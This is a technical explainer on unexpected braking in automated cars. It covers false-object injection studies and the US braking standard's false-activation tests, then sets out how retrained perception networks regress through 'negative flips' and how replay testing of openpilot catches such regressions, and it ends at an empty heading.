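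Zoox drivers described repeated hard braking, sometimes for debris that was not there. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, and reports that current Zoox drivers said the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. Both companies compared the injuries with the millions of miles their cars had driven, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary.

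Perception did not cause all of these stops. BGR mentions "nogo" events, in which the automated system shuts down because of an internal fault and the car stops suddenly. The reports show that lidar and radar do not eliminate unexpected braking, but without a rate for each system, they can't show which kind of car brakes this way less often.

Waymo's behaviour on public roads is consistent with a low braking threshold. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed crashes from a period in which Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles, and found that when the cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In one case, a Waymo stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

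### Injecting false objects into a simulated car

Researchers can measure the effect of false objects directly by adding them to the description of the surroundings that a simulated car receives. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) did this at a junction without traffic lights, where the car had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five vehicles that had right of way. The control software predicted when the junction would be free and adjusted the throttle and brakes to arrive then.

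The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with one of six types of error, including false vehicles, missing vehicles and delayed information. The odds of a collision were about 1 in 100 without injected errors. False vehicles multiplied those odds by 2.23, and missing vehicles by 5.20.

In this scenario, a missing vehicle therefore added about 3.4 times as much to the odds of a collision as a false one did. With that ratio, the formula gives a threshold of about 23%, compared with 1% at a ratio of 100 to 1. The result depends heavily on the scenario and counts every collision as equally bad, but it suggests that using a single threshold for all situations would be a poor choice.

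The study also compared intermittent errors, which the simulator switched on or off at random about every 15 milliseconds, with permanent errors, which lasted for the whole run. Across all six error types, intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34 and permanent errors by 3.86. Permanent errors are probably more dangerous than this figure suggests, because on average only about 18% of the runs in that group contained an error. The simulator decided once per run whether the error would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%.

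The same detail casts doubt on the study's other measure, the smallest distance between the car and the crossing vehicles. This distance averaged 8.62 metres in the runs without injected errors and 1.73 metres less in the permanent group. If only 18% of the runs had caused that drop, the distance in those runs would have to have fallen by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the 8.62-metre average. Something other than the injected errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results look more reliable, because the odds of a collision rose steadily with the probability of an error and were no higher than normal at 1% and 5%.

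All five other vehicles were on the crossing street, so the study did not test for rear-end collisions, the most obvious danger of unexpected braking. Its control software was also much simpler than a real car's.

### The false-activation tests in the US braking standard

The US standard for AEB requires cars to avoid collisions and also limits false braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets two tests for false activation, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, the kind road crews use to cover trenches. In the other, the car passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart.

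Testers run each test both with and without driver braking. The car fails if automatic braking raises the peak deceleration by at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) over what the driver's braking alone would produce. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds, typical of the PE22002 complaints, is an average deceleration of 0.34 g. Testers may use adaptive cruise control, so a car that slowed this much for the plate would fail even if the cruise control did the braking.

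The steel plate seems a better test of radar, which receives a strong echo from metal, than of cameras. Neither test involves a shadow, so a car could pass both and still brake for a bridge's shadow. The test conditions also exclude several other causes of camera errors, including overhead structures, large cracks in the road, and driving towards or away from a low sun.

Two short tests also provide little evidence about rare errors. Each measured approach starts five seconds before the car reaches the plate or the parked cars. If a car had a random false alarm every 7.7 hours, testers would need an average of about 5,600 such approaches to see one.

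The standard's other requirements lead cars to brake earlier. A car has to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. A car braking at 9 m/s² has to start 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit the vehicle at 40 km/h, but 1.2 seconds before at 80 km/h. At the higher speed, the object is farther away when the car has to start braking and the driver has more time left to steer around it, so some of the stops will turn out to have been unnecessary.

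Carmakers have cited this trade-off in arguing against the rule. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the head of their trade group as saying that the standard would make driving unpredictable and erratic. The group has an obvious interest in the outcome, and it challenged the standard in court in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

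On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited tests in which 2025 cars had trouble at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. NHTSA is also seeking comments on technical changes to the standard.

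## Why a better model can fail on cases the old one handled

When engineers retrain a network so that it no longer brakes for the shadow of an overpass, the new version may make fewer errors overall but still fail on some images that the old one handled. A driver who encounters one of these new errors on a daily route will notice it, but may never notice the improvements elsewhere.

### Positive and negative flips

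A *positive flip* is a test case that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. A *negative flip* is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips:

*NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(old prediction correct and new prediction wrong)*

Here *N* is the number of test cases, and the function 1(…) equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise.

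Suppose the old version classifies 9,200 of 10,000 images correctly and the new one 9,400, with 500 positive flips and 300 negative ones. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, and the negative flip rate is 3%. Half of the new version's 600 errors are on images that the old version classified correctly. The accuracy figures give only the difference between the two kinds of flip, so the same 2-point gain could come with anywhere from 0 to 600 negative flips.

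A better total can also hide a decline in one condition, as with the lane detectors in shadow. For example, 200 of the 300 negative flips might fall among 500 images of tree shade. With smaller numbers, engineers need a significance test to rule out chance.

A model that makes more errors has more room for negative flips. To compare models of different accuracy, Yan and colleagues divide the rate by the value they would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated:

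*relative NFR = NFR / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate]*

In the example, the expected value is 92% × 6%, or about 5.5%, so the relative rate is 54%. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes another measure, the share of the old version's correct predictions that stay correct. Here, that share is 8,900 out of 9,200, or 96.7%.

### Random starting values

Training begins with random weights, and different starting weights produce different networks with about the same accuracy. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Both copies classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would turn correct results into errors on 5.2% of the test images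 (the negative flip rate), with no gain in accuracy.

Only some of these flips are borderline cases. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained 256 copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, from different random starts. The copies' raw scores for a given image roughly followed a normal distribution. They also found that a large shift in the scores could flip the classification of an image that the old network had classified by a wide margin.

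Suppose the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class averages 2 points across copies, with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of the copies will get the image wrong. Replacing one randomly chosen copy with another has a 13% chance of causing a negative flip.

Engineers can't find all these cases by checking only the images a network is unsure about. Yan and colleagues found that uncertainty was higher on average for images that flipped, but it did not clearly separate them from the rest. Flips also occurred when both versions started from the same pretrained weights. Two such networks had a negative flip rate of 7.77% on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs.

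### Changes to the architecture and the training data

Most updates also change something on purpose. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of several such changes on ImageNet, without any attempt to prevent flips:

| What changed | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random start | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
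| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161, a different design | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% |
| Twice as many images per category | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice as many categories | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

The change to ResNet-50 reduced the error rate by 4.39 points, so positive flips must have made up about 9.3% of the images. The update introduced roughly one new error for every two it corrected. But a new architecture does not seem to be a particularly strong cause of flips. The relative rate was 27% for ResNet-50 and 25% for DenseNet-161, compared with 30% when only the random start changed, so many of the flips that follow a change of architecture might have occurred in any retraining.

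Adding classes caused the most flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) explains this in terms of the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Each new class adds a score that can narrow this margin. If a driving network learns "scooter rider", for example, a cyclist's margin may shrink because the two look alike, and a small shift in the scores can then flip the result. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), which concerns highly automated driving, requires that learning a new class not harm the others.

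Rebalancing the training data can cause flips even when no class is added. In the earlier example, the training set had 10,000 dark shapes, of which 9,800 were vehicles and 200 were shadows. If engineers add 1,800 shadows after complaints about unexpected braking, the odds that a dark shape is a vehicle fall from 49:1 to 4.9:1. A black truck under a bridge might have an appearance that is ten times as common among shadows as among vehicles. A network that weighs the evidence correctly would put the odds that the truck is a vehicle at 4.9:1 before the change and about 1:2 after it. The retrained network would brake for fewer shadows but no longer classify the truck as a vehicle.

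Retraining can also cause flips in both directions within a single class. *NeuRecover* (2022) calls this a "shuffling effect" and observed it in networks that classify small photographs and pictures of clothing. The number of flips varies widely between tasks. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a network retrained on twice as much data newly failed on 784 of 170,603 test items (0.46%), which were recorded sessions rather than road images.

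### Moved thresholds

Engineers can cause negative flips without changing the network. If they raise a detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, every real pedestrian with a score between those values becomes a negative flip.

Keeping the old detection threshold can also make a better network miss objects that the old one detected. Suppose the old network gives a pedestrian in dark clothes a score of 0.55 and a shadow 0.48, while the new one gives them 0.45 and 0.20. The new network separates the two much better, but at the old threshold of 0.5 it misses the pedestrian. With a threshold of 0.3, it would classify both correctly.

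A change in the test software can look like a change in the model. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests networks that predict how their surroundings will develop, found that revising the test software changed which tests passed even though the weights stayed the same. Engineers should rerun the old version with the revised test software before counting the tests whose results changed between versions. Faults outside the network can also cause real regressions, as broken chip communication did in Tesla's October 2021 release.

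### Compression for older chips

Cars keep their original computers for many years. To fit a newer network onto an older chip, engineers can store each weight with fewer bits, remove weights that contribute little, or train a smaller network to imitate the larger one.

An 8-bit weight between −1 and 1 can take only 256 values, spaced about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes it by up to 0.004. Most outputs will barely change, but a detection with a score of 0.51 may drop below a threshold of 0.5. Removing weights seems riskier for unusual objects, because a weight that matters only for fallen trees contributes little on average.

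Tesla's FSD v14 Lite is a compressed version of its v14 model for cars with the older Hardware 3 computer. According to Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, that computer has 8 GB of memory and can move data about an eighth as fast as the newer hardware. Tesla began sending the software to these cars in June 2026, and owners reported unexpected braking, hesitation and overheating. In a video posted on 21 August, a car running v14.1 Lite drives over a log on a wet, foggy road at 32 mph (51 km/h) without slowing down.

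The video doesn't show whether compression caused the model to miss the log. The full model might have missed it too, and fog may have reduced its contrast. Tesla could test this by running both models on the same recording.

### Training that reduces flips

One simple remedy is to give images that the old version got right more weight in training. When Yan and colleagues tried this with two ResNet-18 networks, the negative flip rate fell only from 6.44% to 5.72%. They had more success with *focal distillation*, which trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was right. For each training image, it adds a penalty proportional to

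*[α + β × 1(old prediction correct)] × D*

where *D* is the difference between the two networks' outputs. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, a given difference costs six times as much on images that the old version got right. This reduced the negative flip rate to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation, with *β* = 0, left 3.90%. The weighting can also go too far. At *β* = 20, the negative flip rate was 6.94% and the error rate 33.55%.

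Focal distillation reduces accuracy more when the new version would otherwise improve more over the old one. In a test that combined a larger network with twice as much training data, it reduced negative flips from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the error rate from 23.81% to 27.90%. Per 100 images, it prevented about one new error but led to about four more errors in total. For a car, that would be a worse result unless the prevented errors were much more dangerous than the others.

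Ensembles reduce flips without this loss of accuracy. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that start from different random values. Yan and colleagues measured a negative flip rate of 1.70% and an error rate of about 26% when the old and new versions each used 16 copies of ResNet-18. In the earlier example with a 2-point lead, averaging 16 copies cuts the standard deviation from 2 points to 0.5, which makes a flip extremely unlikely.

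The drawback is that the car has to run 16 networks. If each takes 10 milliseconds and the chip runs them one after another, they take 160 milliseconds in total, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 4.4 metres.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this delay by training a single network to match the average output of eight. For the change from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, their method reduced negative flips from 4.30% to 2.11% and the error rate from 24.66% to 23.10%. This looks like the best of these options for a car, since the extra work happens before release. But the maker has to train nine networks for each version, and the result applies only if it trained the old version the same way.

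Two other methods suit particular kinds of update. When an update adds categories, Ricci and colleagues give the new ones a bonus in their raw scores during training and remove it afterwards, which makes the network learn wider margins for the old categories. Together with distillation from two networks, this reduced negative flips on ImageNet from 9.15% to 6.09%, with almost the same overall error rate. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, start training from the old network and then take a weighted average of the old and new weights:

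*θ = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_new*

This method produced up to three times fewer negative flips and does not slow the network down, but it was tested only on text and requires both versions to have the same architecture.

An update that allows no negative flips may fix almost nothing. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to repair a network that sorts images of cars into seven classes for security purposes. They adjusted only weights that affected the images the network got wrong and had little effect on those it got right. When they allowed no regressions in either the training or the test images, the repair typically fixed one image or none. Partly hidden cars, which are common in traffic, were the hardest case, and the researchers could not eliminate regressions there at all.

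### Counting flips in object detection

In image classification, each image has one label and each version of the model gives one answer, but a detector returns a list of boxes, and the two versions may return different numbers of them. Engineers therefore have to match each version's boxes to the labelled objects before they can count flips. They usually measure overlap as CULane does for lane lines, dividing the shared area by the total area. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) requires an overlap of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians.

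A negative flip can then be defined as a labelled object for which the old version has a matching box of the right class and the new version does not. The number of negative flips depends heavily on the matching rule. The car 60 metres ahead in the earlier example is 30 pixels wide and 25 high. A box of the right size that is 5 pixels too far to one side has an overlap of 0.71 and counts as a match. At 6 pixels, the overlap is 0.67 and the box no longer counts. An update that moves the box from 5 to 6 pixels off, a difference of 6 centimetres on the road, therefore produces a negative flip.

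False positives need a separate counting rule because they match no labelled object. Engineers could divide a recording into short stretches of road and count each stretch in which only the new version reports a false object. Without such a rule, the negative flip rate would omit the errors that cause much unexpected braking.

They also have to decide whether to count images or objects. In the earlier comparison of two detectors with the same 95% detection rate, the new version missed a stopped car in 50 consecutive images. Counting images gives a negative flip rate of 5%, which shows a change that the detection rate doesn't. Counting objects gives only one flip, even though the failure could cause a crash.

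Researchers do not appear to have published a negative flip rate for driving data or agreed on how to define one for detectors. Experiments on ImageNet show that ordinary retraining causes flips, but their rates can't be used to estimate how many a car maker should expect. The networks in those experiments sort single photographs into hundreds of categories, often with error rates above 20%, whereas a driving system has fewer classes and many successive images of each object.

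### When better perception makes driving worse

An update that improves perception can still make the parts of the system that rely on perception perform worse. Suppose the old perception software reports every distance 10% too short, and engineers have tuned the planner to brake for a stopped car at a reported distance of 45 metres. The car then starts braking 50 metres away. If an update corrects the distances but leaves the planner unchanged, the car starts braking 45 metres away. To stop in time from 80 km/h, it now has to brake at 5.5 m/s² instead of 4.9 m/s².

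Retraining the later parts does not always solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tested a system that estimates depth from two cameras and passes the result to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. They replaced the depth network with one that had a lower error (1.21 pixels instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors on its output. On the KITTI street images, average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for one car detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 for another.

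The likely reason is that depth error was measured as the error in *disparity*, the shift of an object between the two cameras' images. For cameras half a metre apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a disparity that is half a pixel too small adds 10 centimetres to a distance of 10 metres but 2.6 metres to a distance of 50 metres. Both errors receive the same score. The new network was better at close range and worse far away, where most of the cars were.

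The pedestrian results are more surprising. The test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth network was better, yet one detector's average precision fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier, and this apparently made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When it trained only on nearby pedestrians, it scored higher with the new depth network (34.20) than with the old one (30.53). But 34.20 is no better than the original system's 34.42, so the improved depth network brought this detector no overall gain.

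### Repairing the link between perception and driving

In the June 2026 study by Li and colleagues, a change in the perception system's internal numbers cut the driving score from 98.58 to 34.91. Li and colleagues also tested larger updates and compared ways to repair the damage.

One update replaced four wide-angle cameras with six cameras that had mostly narrower views, and both setups included a lidar. Another used perception trained on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded real drives, to drive in a simulator. The researchers could leave the old policy unchanged, retrain it from scratch, or fine-tune it by continuing training from its existing weights. They could also keep the policy and add a *stitching layer*, a small converter that translates the new internal numbers into the old encoding.

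Two kinds of stitching layer were tested, one linear and one convolutional. The linear layer is a single matrix fitted to 2,048 pairs of outputs from the old and new perception networks for the same scenes. The convolutional layer works on a grid of positions and replaces the 32 numbers at each position with 32 weighted sums of them. The table gives the driving score out of 100, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

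| Perception update | No repair | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Linear stitching | Convolutional stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.24 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| New sensors | 15.31 | 97.56 | 97.97 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Trained on real drives | 34.76 | 35.10 | 31.35 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

The sensor change is the clearest case of better perception causing worse driving. The new network mapped the car's surroundings slightly better than the old one, with an overlap score of 0.601 compared with 0.593. But when the new network was used with the old policy, the car completed only 34% of the route on average.

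Stitching was much faster than the alternatives. For the sensor change, retraining took about 22 hours and fine-tuning about 19, while stitching took 55 minutes with a convolutional layer and about a minute with a linear one. Retraining also needed 70,000 simulator steps and fine-tuning needed 50,000, but stitching needed none.

With perception trained on real drives, convolutional stitching appeared to clearly outperform retraining the policy, but the comparison was uneven. The perception network's overlap score in the simulator was only 0.178, so a retrained policy still received a poor description of the road. The researchers trained the stitching layer on simulator data with correct maps, which raised the score to 0.499, so the layer improved perception as well as translating its output. A fairer test would have trained the perception network on the same simulator data before retraining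 the policy.

For the sensor change, retraining and fine-tuning both scored more than 6 points higher than convolutional stitching, a gain that seems worth a day of computing for a car maker. The stronger argument for stitching is that it leaves the policy unchanged, whereas a retrained policy may fail in situations that the old one handled. But the whole system still needs testing after any of these repairs. The driving scores are averages, so a car that scores 98.51 could still fail on a route that the original completed.

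## Testing a new version on recorded drives

Engineers can find many negative flips before release through *replay*, which means running new software on sensor data that cars have already recorded. The old and new versions receive the same images, so any difference between their outputs comes from the software. *replay_testing*, a tool for the open-source robotics framework ROS, uses replay because code is easier to develop on a local computer than on the robot itself. Replay also lets engineers test every new version on a recorded failure, such as an earlier version braking for an overpass's shadow at a particular sun angle.

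### Choosing recordings and fixing the labels

A release test needs a random sample of ordinary driving to measure how often errors occur. It also needs recordings of past failures and rare conditions, because a random sample contains too few of them. Suppose a new version never brakes needlessly in 100 hours of random recordings. It could still brake needlessly once every 33 hours on average, since a version with that error rate has a 5% chance of making no such error in 100 hours.

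Engineers should score past failures separately from the rest of the test images. If they collect 500 images that the old version got wrong, the old version scores zero on them, so the new version cannot score lower, even if it is worse everywhere else.

Testers also need to finalize the labels before they run the new version. If they check labels only where the new version appears wrong, they will remove label errors that lower its score but leave those that raise it. When they find a wrong label later, they should correct it and rescore both versions.

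Labels can favour the old version too. Many teams save time by having a detector draft the labels, which people then correct. If the old detector missed a dark car in the shade and the human checker missed it too, the car has no label. When a new version detects the car, that correct detection is counted as a false positive.

### Turning a failure into a permanent test

When a car brakes for a shadow, engineers first replay the recording with the software the car was running. If the fault doesn't reappear, the cause may be timing or hardware. If it does reappear, they write a pass condition for new versions, for example that the planner must not brake harder than 1 m/s² during the eight-second recording. A condition on the car's behaviour will still work after a redesign, whereas one on a detector's score may not.

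The company comma.ai asks for something similar from outside programmers who want to change openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance system. Its guide *How to contribute* warns that the company rejects improvements whose risk or validation work outweighs their value. A programmer can reduce the risk by first getting comma.ai to accept a test that the current software fails, and then submitting a change that makes the test pass.

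One recording is a narrow test, because a tiny change in a score may be enough to pass it. Engineers can add other drives under the same overpass at different times of day. They also need a recording of a real vehicle stopped in the shade of a bridge, because otherwise a version that ignored every dark shape would pass. All these recordings, and other images from the same drives, have to stay out of the training data.

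### Building a slice of shadow images

A *slice* is a subset of the test data recorded under the same condition, such as low sun or tree shadows. Salay and colleagues suggest choosing the conditions with CV-HAZOP, a method in which engineers go through each stage of a vision system and list what could disturb it. This should turn up conditions that nobody has complained about yet.

For shadows, the time and place of a recording give the sun's position, and a detailed map gives the positions of poles, trees and bridges. An object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h* / tan *α* on flat ground when the sun is at an angle *α* above the horizon. If the sun's compass direction differs from the road's by an angle *β*, the shadow's reach across the road is

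*reach = h sin β / tan α*

Suppose an 8-metre pole stands 6 metres from the centre of the lane, with the sun behind it, 30 degrees above the horizon. If *β* is 20 degrees, the shadow extends 4.7 metres towards the lane and stops short of the centre. If *β* is 40 degrees, it extends 8.9 metres and crosses the centre.

The sun angle and map don't show whether a cloud covered the sun, so engineers also need tags based on the images. Suppose tagging software finds 90% of the images with a shadow across the lane but wrongly tags 5% of the others. If 2% of all images have such a shadow, only 27% of the tags are correct. If engineers first use the sun angle and map to narrow the search to a group in which 30% of images have such a shadow, 89% of the tags are correct.

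The tags that identify images with shadows should not come from the network under test. If it mistakes a shadow for a vehicle, it might not tag the image, and the slice would omit the failures it is meant to include. A second slice from the same roads in cloudy weather is a useful comparison. If the new version gets worse in both, shadows are probably not the reason.

### Running both versions and inspecting the flips

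Engineers start each replay a few seconds before the part they intend to score, so that the tracker can build a history. Running the old version twice is also useful. If its two runs differ, some of the changes in results between versions will come from timing or rounding rather than the update.

After matching each version's outputs to the labels, the engineers count the flips in every slice and examine the negative flips. Reviewers should see the two outputs side by side without knowing which version produced which. They may find that a label is wrong, or that a box has moved just far enough to fall below the overlap threshold. The remaining flips may have something in common, such as occurring at the same bridge.

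### Whether a drop could be chance

Suppose the shadow slice has 400 images, with 20 negative flips (images only the old version got right) and 8 positive flips (images only the new version got right). The new version therefore gets 12 fewer images right, a loss of 3 percentage points in accuracy. An exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired results, measures how likely a loss this large would be by chance alone.

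The test ignores the 372 images on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If neither version is better in shadow, each of the 28 flips is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 is

*p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,8)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036*

Here *C(28,k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 28 flips, and the factor of 2 covers uneven splits in either direction. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven in 3.6% of tests, below the usual 5% threshold.

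Using the same images for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. If the old version had scored 85% on one set of 400 images and the new one 82% on a different set, the usual comparison of two percentages would give a *p* of about 0.25. The number of flips also matters. With 60 negative and 48 positive flips, the loss would still be 3 points, but *p* would be 0.29.

The calculation assumes that the flips are independent, which is often untrue. Salay and colleagues give the example of a detector that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent, but an error caused by the car's reflective paint will recur in every image. Errors caused by shadows probably also recur from one image to the next.

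Suppose the 20 negative flips come from only three bridges, while the 8 positive ones come from eight different places. The new version is then worse at three places and better at eight, which gives *p* = 0.23. The three bridges still need attention, but there is no longer evidence that the new version is worse in shadow generally.

A slice needs at least six flips to produce a significant result at the 5% level, because five flips, all negative, give a *p* of 0.063. If the new version misses two pedestrians that the old one detected, the test will not flag the slice, so someone has to look at the images.

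A statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that the new version is safe. With 20 flips in each direction, the two versions have the same score on the slice, but the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 points either way. To narrow that margin to 1 point at the same flip rates, engineers would need about 3,800 images.

### Testing 200 slices at once

If an update has no effect on any of 200 slices and engineers test each one at the 5% level, they will still get about ten false alarms. The exact test gives somewhat fewer because flips come in whole numbers. A shadow slice with a *p* of 0.036 could easily be one of these false alarms.

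The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A slice is then flagged only if its *p* is below 0.00025. With 28 flips, at least 24 would have to be negative, which amounts to a loss of 5 points. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but a real loss of 3 points would usually go unnoticed.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags, say to 10%. Engineers sort the 200 *p*-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

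*p_k ≤ (k / 200) × 0.10*

where *k* is its position in the list. They flag that slice and all those before it. The smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.0005 if it is the only one to qualify, but the limit rises when many slices show a change. Even so, a slice with a *p* of 0.036 would count only if the method flagged at least 72 slices.

Retesting borderline results on new recordings seems better. About half of the ten false alarms will look like improvements, which leaves five apparent declines. Each has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant decline again on the new data, so a false decline would appear in both tests in only about one release in eight.

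If the 3-point loss is real, a new sample of 400 images has only about an even chance of confirming it, while a sample of 800 would confirm it nearly 90% of the time. Engineers can also choose a few slices before the test and exempt them from the correction. If owners have been complaining about shadows, the shadow slice is an obvious choice, and engineers can judge its result without considering the other 199.

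### Scoring errors by their effect on driving

Even a reliable count of flips doesn't show how much they matter. Salay and colleagues criticise a published safety template for not explaining how a detector's detection rate affects the vehicle's crash rate. The template's sample claims include that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images.

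A score can reflect the consequences of errors by giving each image a weight:

*M = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of images and *wᵢ* is the harm done by the errors in image *i*. Salay and colleagues use a weight of 1 if the image contains the hazardous error the slice is meant to measure, and 0 otherwise. Engineers can also run the planner twice, once on the perception software's output and once on the correct labels, and use the difference in braking as the weight.

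This score can disagree with average precision. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, each showing one car. The old version detects 980 and reports no false objects. The 20 it misses are so far away that the planner would not react to them. The new version detects all 1,000 with confidence above 0.6, but it also reports 40 shadows as vehicles, each with a confidence of 0.55.

Average precision ranks detections by score and measures what fraction are correct as the list gets longer. All 40 false vehicles rank below the lowest-ranked real car, so they don't lower the result, and the new version gets 100 while the old one gets 98. But if the car's score threshold is 0.5, all 40 reach the planner. If each one makes the car brake at 4 m/s² on a clear road, *M* is 0.16 m/s² for the new version and zero for the old one.

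A planner-based weight depends on the planner, so engineers have to use the same planner for both versions. An end-to-end network may have no separate planner that accepts a corrected list of objects. In that case, engineers can compare its planned path with the one a human drove, although there is usually more than one safe path.

Small slices of the test data also need a safety margin. In the stopped-car study by Salay and colleagues, using the upper end of a 99% confidence interval raised the estimated miss rate from about 5% to 6.7% for ordinary scenes and to 11% for the much smaller set of crowded ones. A release rule based on these upper limits gives engineers a reason to collect more data where they have little.

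### Deciding whether to release

A rule that allows no negative flips would block almost every update. Yan and colleagues found a negative flip rate of about 3% even when they replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152. A more workable rule requires the new version to pass every permanent test and show no confirmed decline in the slices that matter most for safety. Engineers should set the limits before they see the results, and someone has to take responsibility for accepting the remaining negative flips.

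An update often makes some conditions safer and others more dangerous. Salay and colleagues treat the total acceptable crash risk as a budget that engineers divide among the hazards, weighting each condition by how often it occurs. Suppose an update raises the rate of needless braking in tree shade from 0.2 to 0.5 events per 1,000 km and lowers it elsewhere from 0.2 to 0.15. If shade makes up 10% of driving, the overall rate still falls from 0.2 to 0.185.

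The update is an improvement by that measure, but a driver who commutes on a tree-lined road will have two and a half times as many events as before. Engineers therefore need a limit for each slice as well as for the total.

### What openpilot's public tests check

Outsiders can examine openpilot's tests because it is open source. The software consists of separate programs, called processes, for tasks such as planning and steering control. The documentation page *Process replay* describes a test that runs a recorded stretch of driving through each process and compares the output with a stored reference. The test includes one recording for each make of car.

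The test fails if the output changes at all, for better or worse, except in fields that the tester has chosen to ignore. If the change was unintended, the programmer has to find the cause. Otherwise, the new output becomes the reference for later tests, so an intended change that is harmful can get through unless a reviewer notices the problem.

Programmers who propose a change to comma's software must state its purpose and explain how they tested it, and the change must pass the automated tests. If it affects how a car steers or accelerates, comma also expects plots from before and after the change. The company decides what to accept, but its guide does not name an approver or set a numerical safety limit.

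An exact comparison suits code that should behave the same after a clean-up, but it is of little use for a retrained network because nearly all the outputs change slightly. The nine processes listed on the documentation page include planning, control and driver monitoring, but not the driving network. For the driving network, comma now plots the old and new outputs for the programmer to check by eye.

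The company also publishes test reports on its networks. One example in *openpilot 0.9.9*, a 2025 release post, compares a network's output with the path a human drove through a complicated layout of traffic cones. The same post lists a fix for a regression that affected the button that turns on openpilot in some older Hyundais. A replay test with only one recording per make could easily miss a fault that affects only older models.

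Some replays run on the hardware that drivers use. According to *openpilot Documentation*, comma keeps ten of its devices in a closet, where they continuously replay routes with the latest software. This can reveal overheating or late results that a desktop computer would not show. It might also catch a fault like Tesla's broken chip communication of October 2021, but only if the test included waking the device from standby.

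#### What companies report about their releases

Comma provides its own evidence for a release, and only some of it is numerical. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) reported much better detection of stopped cars ahead, especially at low speed. Comma had changed a filter so that training ignored 52% of low-speed frames instead of 78%, and had tested the result on real drives and 25 simulated approaches. The percentages describe the training data, so they don't show how many fewer cars the new version misses.

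For *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma cited usage data showing that drivers with the early test version were choosing more often to let the network control their speed. This suggests that they liked how it drove, but people who install test software are not typical drivers, and a smoother drive isn't necessarily safer.

Larger companies' public claims, such as Tesla's claim that FSD 14.3 reacts faster, can be just as hard to check. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published a framework for its safety case in 2021. Salay and colleagues note that even the framework's most detailed claims are general, such as that the engineering process is "appropriate for safety critical design".

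### What replay can't show

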